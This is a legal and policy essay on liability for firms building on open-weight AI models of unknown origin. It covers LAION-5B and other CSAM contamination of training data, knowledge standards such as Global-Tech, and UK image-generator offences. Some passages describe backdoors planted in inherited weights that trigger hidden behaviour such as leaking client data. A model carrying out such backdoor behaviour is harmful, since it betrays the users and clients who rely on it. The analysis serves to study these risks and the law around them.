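# Knowledge and intent standards for liability when the origin of model weights is unknown

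## Inherited weights and the mental states the law asks about

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds to a user's input. Training a large model from scratch costs more than most companies can afford, so many build on weights that someone else trained. A model is "open-weight" if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, though the developer usually keeps the training data private.

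Suppose a company builds a product on weights of unknown origin, and the training data turns out to have contained illegal images, or the model misbehaves in a way somebody planted there. In many legal systems, the company's liability then depends on what it intended, knew, suspected or should have found out. Judges and legislators developed these categories of mental state for people who could inspect the thing in question, such as a parcel or a second-hand car. A company can have a complete copy of a model and still have no way to check the facts that determine its liability.

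### How weights pass from hand to hand

The chain starts with an upstream developer, who trains a model and uploads the weights, most often to Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than two million models. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ways of making a new model from an old one. Fine-tuning trains the weights further on new data. Quantization stores each number less precisely, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Merging combines the weights of several models, typically by averaging them, and distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. People often upload the result as a new model, which others then modify in turn. Eventually a deployer uses a descendant of the original in a product.

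These family trees get large. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) shows one IBM language model with 146 documented derivatives. Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, had 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face, with roughly 200 added every day, according to a Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's own figure is over 300,000.

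Many copies also reach users through a middleman. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion Hugging Face downloads and found that three groups that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. A company that believes it runs a famous developer's model may well have taken its copy from a volunteer group.

In ordinary software, package managers (the programs that fetch and install code libraries) automatically record each library's version and source. Model platforms have no equivalent and rely on what the uploader types in. Ajibode and colleagues studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the entries for licence and method of derivation were empty. When they trained classifiers to predict the missing labels from each model's configuration file and tags, the number of derivation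 chains they could trace rose from 31,795 to 131,788. About three quarters of those chains could not be traced from what uploaders had declared. The added labels are predictions, and they cover how someone made a model and under what licence, not what data went into it.

Public information about training data has become scarcer. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of its training data requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

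### Why nobody can read the data off the numbers

A company with the weights in hand might hope to do without documentation. It cannot, because of how training works. The model processes a small batch of examples, an algorithm computes in which direction each weight should move to reduce the error, and all the weights shift slightly. This repeats a very large number of times. The end value of any one weight is therefore

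final weight = starting weight + change₁ + change₂ + … + changeₙ

with one change for each batch. Anyone who downloads the model gets the left-hand side only. A total does not reveal its terms, any more than a closing bank balance reveals the deposits, and here each change also depended on where all the other weights stood at that moment. Fine-tuning adds more terms to the sum, quantization rounds it off, and merging averages several sums together.

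With the right prompt, a model will sometimes reproduce a passage or picture from its training data, which is good evidence that the item was there. Failing to extract an item shows very little. Researchers have had more success identifying a model's ancestry than its training data. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) works out which model descends from which, assuming that every model in the family is available for comparison and that each has exactly one parent. These assumptions fail if a model was merged from several parents or an intermediate version was never published. Even a perfect family tree would only identify the models the company could ask about, not the data they were trained on.

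### How common the situation is

Nobody has a good count of the companies that depend on open weights. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise". Most of them count the tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) passing through one company's systems. At Databricks, a data-platform company whose figures draw on traffic from more than 10,000 organisations (Le Monde Informatique, *IA en entreprise*, 2026), the open-weight share rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November (Blake, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, 2026). At Vercel, a web-hosting company popular with software developers, the share was 56% in August, but those tokens accounted for only 14% of estimated spending (Vaughan-Nichols, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, 2026). Menlo Ventures (2026), which invests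 in the closed-model company Anthropic, reports in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* that open models account for 19% of enterprise usage, up from 11% a year earlier, and 4% of spending.

The direction of open-weight adoption is clear, but how far it has gone is uncertain. Kulp interviewed executives in August for *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (2026) and found that open weights were still "far from the norm" in large companies, though many experiments were under way.

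Token counts also combine companies that change a model's weights with the larger number that only call an open-weight model run by a hosting provider. *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report by 观察者网 on the Menlo survey, puts the share of AI developers who train models further at 10%, up from 6% in 2025. Of those, 91% rely on outside partners to do it, which adds another party between the upstream developer and the product.

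Free weights are attractive because they are now close to the best that money can buy. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes each open model's benchmark score and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of four months since January. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag in cybersecurity, where capabilities can most obviously be used for both good and harm. A small company can thus acquire, for free and with almost no paperwork, abilities that only the leading laboratories could offer earlier the same year.

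### A firm with a thin model card

A hypothetical firm of thirty people sells software to online shops and wants to offer a service that writes product descriptions and generates product pictures. Its engineers find a modified version of a well-known open-weight model on Hugging Face that handles both text and images, uploaded by an account none of them recognises. The model card, the page describing the model, names the original model and a licence, and has one line about "additional training on curated data". The firm downloads the weights, fine-tunes them on 20,000 of its clients' product listings and sells the result by subscription, which makes it both a fine-tuner and a deployer.

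The firm cannot tell whether the original training data or the "curated" addition included illegal images. It also cannot tell whether the unknown uploader planted a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model may also have dangerous abilities that the original developer trained it not to use and that later training has exposed again.

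*Unlocking the Weights*, the law firm Cooley's advice to companies using third-party weights, tells them to investigate the weights' provenance "to the extent possible", especially if someone has modified the model or it came through an intermediary. Cooley also warns that companies running a model themselves may have no indemnity (a supplier's promise to cover their losses). The advice is sensible, but "to the extent possible" doesn't settle how far a company must look. Still, once such advice circulates widely, a firm will find it harder to argue that no reasonable company would have looked.

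### From purpose to no mental state at all

American criminal law has the clearest vocabulary for states of mind, set out in section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, completed the Code in 1962 as a model for state legislatures to copy. It has four terms: purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. The drafters wanted legislatures to use these and drop older words such as "maliciously", which have no fixed meaning, according to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*. Courts and civil statutes still use some other categories, and a full scale has seven steps.

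| State of mind | What it takes | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A conscious aim to do the act or cause the result | It picks the model in order to generate illegal images |
| Actual knowledge | Awareness of the fact itself or, for a result, practical certainty | The uploader tells an engineer by email that the added data contained illegal images |
| Wilful blindness | Belief that the fact is highly probable, and deliberate steps to avoid learning it | An engineer finds strong signs of illegal images in a published list of the data, and a manager forbids anyone to open the rest |
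| Recklessness | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | The firm reads a credible warning about backdoors in this uploader's models and releases the service untested |
| Constructive knowledge | Reason to know the fact, whether or not the person did | The same warning stood at the top of the download page, and nobody at the firm read it |
| Negligence | Failure to take the care, or notice the risk, that a reasonable person would have | The firm releases the service untested, with no warning to go on, although its competitors all test theirs |
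| None | A defect or harm, and its cause | A backdoor that no existing test would have found leaks a client's data |

The last row is strict liability, the usual approach to defective products in Europe.

Constructive knowledge and negligence are easy to confuse because both can rest on something the firm failed to notice. Under constructive knowledge, the law treats the firm as if it knew a particular fact, so a rule that requires knowledge of that fact can apply. Negligence is a judgment on the firm's conduct, which can fall short even when there is no single fact the firm should have known. Criminal negligence under the Model Penal Code requires a gross deviation from reasonable care, while an ordinary civil suit requires only a failure to take reasonable care.

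### Wilful blindness: Global-Tech v. SEB

The leading American statement on wilful blindness is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). SEB, a French company, held an American patent on a deep fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer and subsidiary of Global-Tech, agreed to supply fryers to an American competitor of SEB. As Foley's *Supreme Court Says Willful Blindness Can Satisfy Knowledge Requirement For Induced Infringment* recounts, Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then asked an American patent lawyer for an opinion that it was free to sell the design, without mentioning the copying. SEB sued for inducing infringement, which requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe a patent.

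The lower court had thought it enough that Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The U.S. Supreme Court found this too loose because a known risk is less than a high probability, and indifference is less than active avoidance. It required that the defendant "subjectively believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists" and "take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact". The Court meant these conditions to be stricter than recklessness, which requires only that a person know of a serious risk and go ahead anyway. It considered a wilfully blind person, who thinks a fact is probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it, as culpable as one who knows. Pentalpha still lost under this test, largely because of what it had kept from its lawyer.

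Justice Kennedy argued in dissent that someone can believe a fact is highly probable and still conclude that it is false. He said judges should not stretch a statute that requires "knowledge" to cover a state of mind that merely resembles it. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the majority's decision could set the standard for all federal crimes that require knowledge.

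The Model Penal Code's standard for knowledge is easier to satisfy. Under section 2.02(7), a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it does not exist. Deliberate avoidance is not required. Suppose the firm's chief engineer thinks it 80% likely that the added data contained illegal images and does nothing about it. That probably amounts to knowledge under the Code, but probably not under *Global-Tech*, because the engineer took no step to avoid learning the truth.

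Both parts of the *Global-Tech* test are hard to apply to inherited weights. The first requires a belief about a particular fact. A firm may know that most uploaders document their models badly, but that general unease is hardly a belief that this one model very probably learned from illegal images. The second requires deliberate steps to avoid learning the fact, which presupposes that the firm could have learned it. Pentalpha could have told its lawyer that it had copied SEB's fryer. A firm using inherited weights can write to the uploader, read what the original developer published and run some tests, but it can learn little beyond that. The test also creates a perverse incentive not to inquire, because a firm that starts an inquiry, gets worried and stops is exposed to a finding of wilful blindness, while a firm that never asks is comparatively safe unless some other rule obliges it to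 look.

### Which fact, how certain, and who proves it

"Did the firm know?" contains three separate questions, though lawyers and policymakers often treat it as one. A rule can be lenient on one of the three and severe on another.

One question is what the firm must have known. The Model Penal Code requires a state of mind "with respect to each material element" of an offence, so a court has to consider each element separately. If it were a crime to knowingly possess a model trained on illegal images, the firm would know that it had the model. Under section 2.01(4) of the Code, possession requires only that someone knowingly received the thing or was aware of controlling it for long enough to get rid of it. The court would also have to decide whether "knowingly" covers the images. New Hampshire's *General Requirements of Culpability*, which follows the Code closely, applies a stated mental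 state to every material element unless the legislature plainly meant otherwise. Under that rule, the firm would have a defence if it honestly believed the training data contained no illegal images, because, as *§ 12.04 Model Penal Code* explains, a mistake of fact excuses when it rules out the required state of mind. The firm would not have this defence if the legislature had applied "knowingly" only to possession.

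For model weights, the relevant fact may be the training data, the hidden behaviour or the risk of harm, and the firm may know one without knowing the others. It could learn that the original data contained illegal images even though the model writes good product descriptions. It could also notice that a certain string of characters makes the model print other clients' data, without knowing which earlier model caused this.

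Suppose the firm puts the chance of a backdoor at 5%. That is far short of knowledge and well short of a high probability. Taking the risk could still be reckless, because the risk could be substantial and unjustifiable if the backdoor would expose every client's customer records and a week of testing would have cut the chance considerably. Neither the Code nor *Global-Tech* gives a percentage, and courts are unlikely to supply one.

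In a criminal trial the prosecution must prove each element beyond reasonable doubt, while in most civil cases the claimant must show that its account is more likely than not to be true. Defendants rarely admit knowledge, so the proof is usually circumstantial, as it was against Pentalpha. In the firm's case it would consist of emails, download logs and test results, or the lack of them. But these only show what happened inside the firm. The uploader, who may be anonymous, holds the evidence of what they put into the weights, and without it a claim may fail before the court considers the firm's state of mind.

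A presumption, a fact that the court takes as established unless the other side disproves it, can reverse that position. A legislature could have courts presume that the weights contained the alleged defect, or that the firm knew of it. The firm could use its own files to rebut the presumption of knowledge, but to rebut the presumption of a defect it would need evidence about a training process it never saw, which signed provenance records might help provide. A statute that requires actual knowledge but presumes it from a blank model card could easily be harder on the firm than a negligence rule under which the claimant has to prove everything.

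## LAION-5B: illegal images in the training data of widely copied models

LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B in 2022 for anyone to use, whereas most training data is closed to outsiders. The dataset is an index of 5.85 billion pictures on the web, and developers trained early versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image generators, on parts of it. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the misuse of online technology, showed that some entries linked to photographs of real children being sexually abused, which child-safety organisations call child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

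Each entry in LAION-5B gives a picture's web address, caption and dimensions, but not the picture itself. It also includes a few automatic scores, one of which estimates how likely the picture is to be "not safe for work". LAION collected the entries from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. To train a model, a developer runs a program that visits the addresses and downloads the pictures that are still available.

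### Searching without looking at the pictures

Ordinary researchers in the United States cannot legally view suspected CSAM to confirm what it is. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) relied mainly on hashes, short codes computed from images and compared with the codes of images that investigators have already identified. A perceptual hash can catch altered copies because it stays nearly the same when someone resizes the picture, whereas a cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes. Thiel's team sent web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that uses perceptual hashes, and Microsoft fetched and checked the pictures, so none of them passed through Stanford's computers.

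Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that the service accepted five addresses a second by default. Checking the whole index at that speed would have taken 37 years, so the team had to guess where to look. A first sample, prompted by an outsider's tip, produced no matches. The team then tried the entries that LAION had scored as most likely to be unsafe, and found some. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that may legally view such material, reviewed the matches and removed the false alarms.

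The team used the confirmed images to search for similar ones. Each picture in the index has an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for similar pictures, so a nearest-neighbour search around the confirmed images produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA. On pictures that PhotoDNA did not recognise, the team ran a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn, which estimates whether an uncatalogued image shows abuse, and sent the highest-scoring ones to Canada. The team also compared the cryptographic hashes in the index with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of CSAM in the United States.

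The team found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). The suspected images make up one in every 1.8 million entries. Thiel considered the total an undercount because the lists of known images are incomplete and about 30% of the addresses he checked no longer worked. His "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times higher.

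The study concluded that having a copy of the dataset with the pictures downloaded, even in late 2023, "implies the possession of thousands of illegal images". Courthouse News reported that the study advised most holders of such copies to delete them or have them cleaned. The study also said that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without added safety measures "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible".

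The study was more cautious about how the illegal images had affected the models. An image generator trained on adult pornography and harmless pictures of children can combine the two. The abuse images probably had some influence beyond that, but perhaps not a large one. So a company cannot infer that its model was trained on CSAM just because the model can produce it.

### What became of the dataset and the models

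LAION took the index offline on 19 December 2023, the day before the study came out, and urged users to delete or clean their copies. If LAION had then published a version with only the illegal entries removed, anyone with the old index could have compared the two and obtained a list of addresses of abuse images. To prevent this, LAION (2024) also removed tens of millions of other entries, and released the result, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024.

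LAION found 2,236 links that matched lists from Thiel and from two child-protection organisations. It called this an upper bound that refuted the larger estimates. But the count covers only pictures whose exact hashes or addresses were on those lists, so it misses resized copies and images nobody had reported. LAION also argued that more than half of the 2,236 links were probably dead. Dead links limit what someone with the index can download today, but a developer who downloaded the pictures in 2022 will have got some that have since disappeared, and may have trained a model on them.

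The models were harder to deal with. At the end of December 2023, Thiel told Hendrix that thousands of models probably descended from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and that he knew of no platform that had removed any. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, told 404 Media that another company, RunwayML, had released version 1.5 and that Stability's own models were trained on a filtered subset of the dataset. Thiel said the first models were trained on a broad cross-section of the dataset, including the pictures that LAION's score marked as unsafe.

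ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that Thiel praised LAION's clean-up in August 2024. Runway withdrew version 1.5 from Hugging Face the same week. Many people already had copies by then, and a mirror appeared on the same site.

It is hard to tell which models were trained on LAION's data. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) lists Google's Imagen among those trained on subsets of LAION-5B, but Google told 404 Media that Imagen had never used LAION-5B and that only an unreleased research version was trained on LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) points out that growing secrecy about training data makes this even harder for current image generators.

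### NudeNet and the Amazon reports

NudeNet, which researchers use to build tools that detect nudity, is much smaller than LAION-5B but has a much higher rate of contamination. The website Academic Torrents had offered it for download since June 2019. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* that nearly 680 of NudeNet's more than 700,000 images were known or suspected abuse images or other harmful pictures of minors. More than 120 showed identified victims. The rate is about one in 1,000, though the Centre counted a wider category of images than Thiel did.

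Unlike LAION-5B, the NudeNet dataset contains the pictures themselves, so everyone who downloaded it received them. The Centre found more than 250 academic works that cited or used the dataset or a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined, 13 had used the dataset and 29 had relied on the classifier. Researchers who relied on the classifier may never have had an illegal image on their computers, only weights trained on such images.

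In January 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reported that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of suspected CSAM items in data it had gathered for its models. Three months later, Amazon (2026) wrote to Senator Charles Grassley that its scanners had flagged 1,098,047 items from the public web during 2025, and that it had removed them all before training and reported them to NCMEC. When staff reviewed the items, they found that 4,376 were CSAM, and Amazon retracted its reports of the other 99.6%.

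On its page *Generative AI (GAI)*, NCMEC still counts 1.1 million reports from Amazon for 2025 and does not mention the retraction. NCMEC says these reports contained no actionable information. It separately lists more than 12,000 reports of CSAM that companies said they had found in training data.

Amazon removed the material before training, so the episode is not evidence that its models learned from abuse images. It does show that a single match proves little. Amazon set its threshold low to avoid missing anything, a spokesperson said in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), and as a result only one match in 250 was correct. An engineer who saw such a match and knew the error rate would have had good reason to believe that the picture was legal.

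### Images, links and weights

A company in this supply chain might hold the pictures, a list of links to them, or weights that a developer trained on the pictures. American law clearly covers the pictures, but it is unclear whether it covers the links or the weights.

Section 2252A of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to knowingly possess "any other material that contains an image of child pornography", the statute's older term for CSAM. The maximum sentence is ten years, or twenty if the image shows a child under twelve. Knowingly receiving or distributing such images carries five to twenty years. A hard drive holding downloaded LAION-5B pictures is plainly "material" of this kind.

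The law on distributing links to such pictures is unsettled. Richard Vencu, LAION's lead engineer, guessed in a 2021 chat message that distributing one could be illegal, while LAION has always stressed that it never distributed any pictures. 404 Media found it unclear how current law would treat a list of links. Section 2252A also punishes anyone who "knowingly accesses with intent to view" such material, but a developer whose program fetches billions of pictures that no one will look at hardly fits that description.

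Gupta (2024), in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*, thinks model weights are probably not a "visual depiction" and so fall outside the statute, even when somebody has deliberately trained them on CSAM. However, federal law also covers electronically stored data that a computer can convert into an image, and researchers have got Stable Diffusion to generate pictures almost identical to ones in its training data. A prosecutor might therefore call a model's weights a stored copy of a particular abuse photograph, but would have to show that the model can reproduce that photograph, and most training pictures cannot be recovered in this way. CHILD USA's *Legal and Regulatory Frameworks for Addressing AI-Generated CSAM* lists the use of real CSAM in training data among the points on which legislation is unclear.

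Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, urges Congress to write a narrow law on models trained on photographs of real abuse. The U.S. Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment protects wholly synthetic child sex abuse images unless they are obscene, because making them harms no child. Pfefferkorn argues that this protection does not apply if the model learned from real abuse images. Two identical synthetic images could then differ in legality because of training data that neither the user nor the deployer can examine.

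### What "knowingly" requires

In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court held that "knowingly" in section 2252 requires the prosecution to prove the defendant knew that the material was sexually explicit and that it showed a minor. The defendant ran a video business and had sold tapes of a performer who was under 18 when she made them. Grammatically, the statute seemed to require only that he knew he was shipping tapes. The Court rejected this reading because it would criminalize a courier who delivers a box labelled "film" and a shop that returns a roll of photographs it has not looked at. Courts read the neighbouring section 2252A the same way.

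Pfefferkorn nonetheless calls the offence "tantamount to a strict liability offense". She is comparing it with obscenity cases, where a jury must also weigh community standards and artistic value. The description is fair for a person who has opened the files, but the knowledge requirement is a real obstacle to prosecuting a company with billions of pictures that nobody has looked at.

There is evidence that people at LAION knew of a risk. Vencu also wrote in the message about the filters that "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 someone reported a suspicious entry to Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset. Seven months later, one of LAION-5B's engineers replied that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway. This evidence might support a finding of recklessness, but section 2252A requires knowledge.

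Before Thiel's study came out in December 2023, everyone else who had downloaded the pictures resembled the courier. A company that has read the study and still keeps its full copy of the pictures knows that the drive holding them contains illegal images, although it could not identify one. If the "material" in the statute is the drive, a prosecutor has a strong argument that this knowledge is enough. Thiel thought nobody was sure, because lawmakers had not considered a case of a thousand illegal images among nearly six billion.

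With smaller subsets, knowledge becomes a matter of probability. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) warns that PLIP, a model for interpreting pathology images, may have learned from CSAM because its developers took 32,000 pictures from LAION-5B without rigorous filtering. For pictures drawn at random, the chance of including at least one of the 3,226 suspected images is

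chance = 1 − (1 − 3,226 / 5,850,000,000)ⁿ

where n is the number of pictures. For 32,000 pictures the chance is just under 2%, for one million it is 42%, and for ten million over 99%. Developers don't choose at random, and a set of pathology images is presumably safer than the formula suggests, while a set of pornographic ones is far more dangerous. Still, PLIP's developers could hardly have believed that illegal images were highly probable, as *Global-Tech*'s test for wilful blindness requires. A developer with ten million unfiltered pictures, who has read the study, could hardly believe anything else. That would meet the first half of the test. The second half requires deliberate steps to avoid the truth, and simply not running a scan may not be one.

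### Why a company might prefer not to scan

Suppose a developer has scraped ten million pictures and wonders whether to scan them. If it does and finds five abuse images, it now knowingly possesses them. Section 2252A provides a defence, but only for someone who had fewer than three images, promptly and in good faith destroyed them or reported them to the police, and let nobody except the police see them in the meantime. With five images, the developer has no such defence, however fast it acts. The defence also applies only to the charge of possession, so it would not protect someone who knew what the pictures were when they received them.

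A prosecutor would be unlikely to charge a developer that immediately reported what it found, but the developer would be relying on the prosecutor's restraint. It would also have created evidence for civil suits. Victims can sue over violations of section 2252A without waiting for a conviction and, according to CHILD USA, can claim $150,000 for each violation regardless of their actual loss.

The law requires little of a developer that does not inspect its training data. Section 2258A of Title 18 requires online service providers to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC once they know of it, but does not require them to search for it. It is also doubtful whether a company that only downloads images to train its own models counts as a provider. "Companies just don't want to know," Marcus Rogers, a professor of computer forensics at Purdue University, told 404 Media. Bryce Westlake, who researches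 child exploitation, suggested that dataset builders ignore the problem because they have no complete solution and would have to act if they drew attention to it.

These are experts' impressions, and some companies do look for illegal images. Amazon scanned billions of items under a voluntary industry commitment, and other companies filed most of the 12,000 reports in NCMEC's separate count. But Amazon had the resources to review a million false alarms and already had a channel for reporting to NCMEC. A company daunted by both the review and the reporting has a good legal reason not to start scanning.

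The firm of thirty people from the earlier example wants to know whether its image generator learned from CSAM, but it has no training images to scan. About all it could do is prompt the model for abuse images, which might itself be a crime. In Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Pfefferkorn recommends that Congress let AI companies run such tests without fear of prosecution, as the United Kingdom has begun to do with a testing defence. But a model can produce such images without having learned from any, so a test would show the firm what its model can produce, not what was in the training data.

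### The PROACTIV AI Data Act

In July 2025, Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced a bill meant to reduce the legal risk of scanning. The *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, a year to publish a voluntary framework for finding, removing and reporting CSAM in training data. AI developers and data collectors that followed the framework would be immune from any "cause of action" over these activities, unless they acted with intentional misconduct, actual malice, recklessness or gross negligence.

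Under the bill, nobody could successfully sue the developer with ten million scraped pictures merely for running the scan or for reporting a picture that turned out to be legal. Amazon's million false alarms suggest that mistaken reports are a real concern. But "cause of action" usually means a civil claim, so the bill may not reduce the risk of prosecution, and it doesn't change the two-image limit. The immunity also doesn't clearly cover having held the pictures before the scan, or an earlier model trained on them. A developer worried about an earlier model would still have some reason not to scan.

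The thirty-person firm would gain almost nothing. The framework would exclude companies that are "solely" deployers or users. The firm also fine-tunes, so it might escape that exclusion if a court accepted that fine-tuning "produces" an AI system. But the bill covers only datasets built with automated crawlers or scraping tools. The firm's 20,000 product listings came from its clients, and someone else holds any scraped pictures used to train the original weights.

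The bill would not require anyone to scan, and it leaves section 2258A unchanged. In January 2024, Gupta had proposed a much harsher rule, under which anyone who releases web-scale data without vetting it would be strictly liable. Dataset publishers would no longer benefit from not knowing what their data contained, but the rule would not affect a developer that kept its data private and released only the weights.

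The Senate referred the PROACTIV bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiList's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) records no action since. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list last updated in August, includes only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

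## The UK offences on image generators: three tests in one statute

American law leaves it unclear whether a company can commit an offence simply by owning a model. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, settles the question for two kinds of image generator. Section 72 covers models for producing child sexual abuse images. Section 99 covers "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph of an adult into a fake nude.

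Both offences depend on what the model is for, not on its training data. A company does not commit either offence merely because its weights derive from a contaminated dataset such as LAION-5B, and a model trained only on legal images can still be an illegal generator. The knowledge and intent standard varies with what the company does.

| Conduct | What decides liability |
|---|---|
| Possessing or supplying a generator of child abuse images | Whether the defendant can prove that it did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what the thing was |
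| Making or adapting one | Whether the defendant made or adapted it "for use" in creating such images, with no defence of ignorance |
| Making, adapting or supplying a nudification tool | What a reasonable person would think it was for, and whether the defendant took all reasonable steps against misuse |
| Storing either kind for a user | Whether the host knew, and whether it promptly removed the item once it did |

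Section 99 has been in force since 29 June 2026. The Act's official text of 25 August gave no start date for section 72. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act*, a law firm's guide for police forces, explains that the June regulations brought in only a first group of provisions and that the rest depend on later regulations. Until section 72 comes into force, a model tuned to produce abuse images remains legal to own in the UK, although the images themselves are illegal, according to the Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026).

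### Having no cause to suspect

Section 72 adds section 46A to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, with a maximum sentence of five years. It defines a "CSA image-generator" as a thing made or adapted for use in creating child sexual abuse images or facilitating their creation. A "thing" can be a program, information in electronic form or a service, so the offence covers weights on a disk and a model that customers use by subscription. The images covered include realistic fakes and "prohibited images", a category in older law that includes drawings.

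The prosecution must show that the item was such a generator and that the defendant possessed or supplied it. Under section 72, the defendant then has a defence if they prove that they "did not know, and did not have cause to suspect" what it was. When an English statute requires the accused to prove something, they usually have to show that it is more likely than not. Under section 2252A, by contrast, an American prosecutor has to prove knowledge beyond reasonable doubt. Cause to suspect is a lower threshold than constructive knowledge, which requires reason to know the fact.

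The Act does not define "cause to suspect". In *R v Lane and Letts* (2018), a case about funding terrorism, the UK Supreme Court held that the similar phrase "reasonable cause to suspect" does not require the accused to have suspected anything, if a reasonable person with the information available to them would have. On that approach, a warning at the top of a download page probably gives cause to suspect even if nobody at the company read it, but the contents of a training set that the developer never disclosed do not.

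Suppose the unknown uploader in the example of the thirty-person firm had secretly tuned the model to produce abuse images. The firm would have possessed a generator since it downloaded the model, and would supply one whenever it sold a subscription. Its defence would rest largely on the model card. The card's phrase "additional training on curated data" is vague, but so are most model cards, and vagueness about data is hardly cause to suspect this crime. The defence would be much weaker if the same account had also uploaded models advertised for sexual pictures of young-looking characters. A customer's complaint six months after launch could end the defence from that day, because the firm would still be possessing and supplying the generator.

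The test therefore imposes no duty to inquire before there is any sign of trouble. But the company has to prove that there was no such sign, so it has good reason to read the model card, check the uploader's other work and keep copies of both. Under the American position on training images, by contrast, investigating mainly creates evidence of knowledge. A second defence covers someone who received a generator unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, so it doesn't help a company that chose to download the model.

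A company's liability also depends on who in the company had the suspicion. Section 250 of the Act, in force since 29 June, makes an organisation guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Previously this rule covered only certain economic crimes, as Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* points out. If the firm's chief engineer sees a credible warning and keeps the service running, the firm will probably be guilty along with the engineer. The firm's liability is less clear if only a junior employee saw the warning. Directors who consent to the company's offence or connive in it are also personally liable.

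### Making or adapting a model "for use"

The defence of having no cause to suspect covers possessing, supplying and offering to supply, but not making or adapting. Fine-tuning a model is adapting it, so at first sight the defence is available to a deployer who uses a model unchanged but not to someone who fine-tunes it.

However, the fine-tuner must "make or adapt a thing for use" in creating abuse images. An earlier version of the offence for Northern Ireland, in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, prohibited making, adapting, possessing or supplying a generator. The government then separated making from possessing and attached the words "for use" directly to making and adapting. UK Parliament's *Second Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved on Report* (2026) describes this as a drafting change to clarify how the offence operates.

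"For use" could refer to the fine-tuner's purpose. The firm adapted its model to make product pictures, so under this reading it would be innocent even if its 20,000 listings contained abuse images and the model became better at producing them. The words could instead refer to what the finished model is suited to, whatever its maker intended. The firm could then be guilty of adapting the model, with no chance to show that it didn't know about the images or their effect.

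The first reading is more likely to be right, because English courts presume that a serious offence requires a guilty state of mind unless Parliament clearly says otherwise. That reading would also explain why makers have no defence of ignorance, since somebody who adapts a model to produce abuse images must know what it is for. The factsheet describes offenders who train off-the-shelf models on abuse imagery, or on the likeness of a specific child, and sell the results. One anonymous web page linked to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. But Parliament wrote a knowledge defence for one half of the offence and not the other, and a prosecutor could argue that the omission was deliberate.

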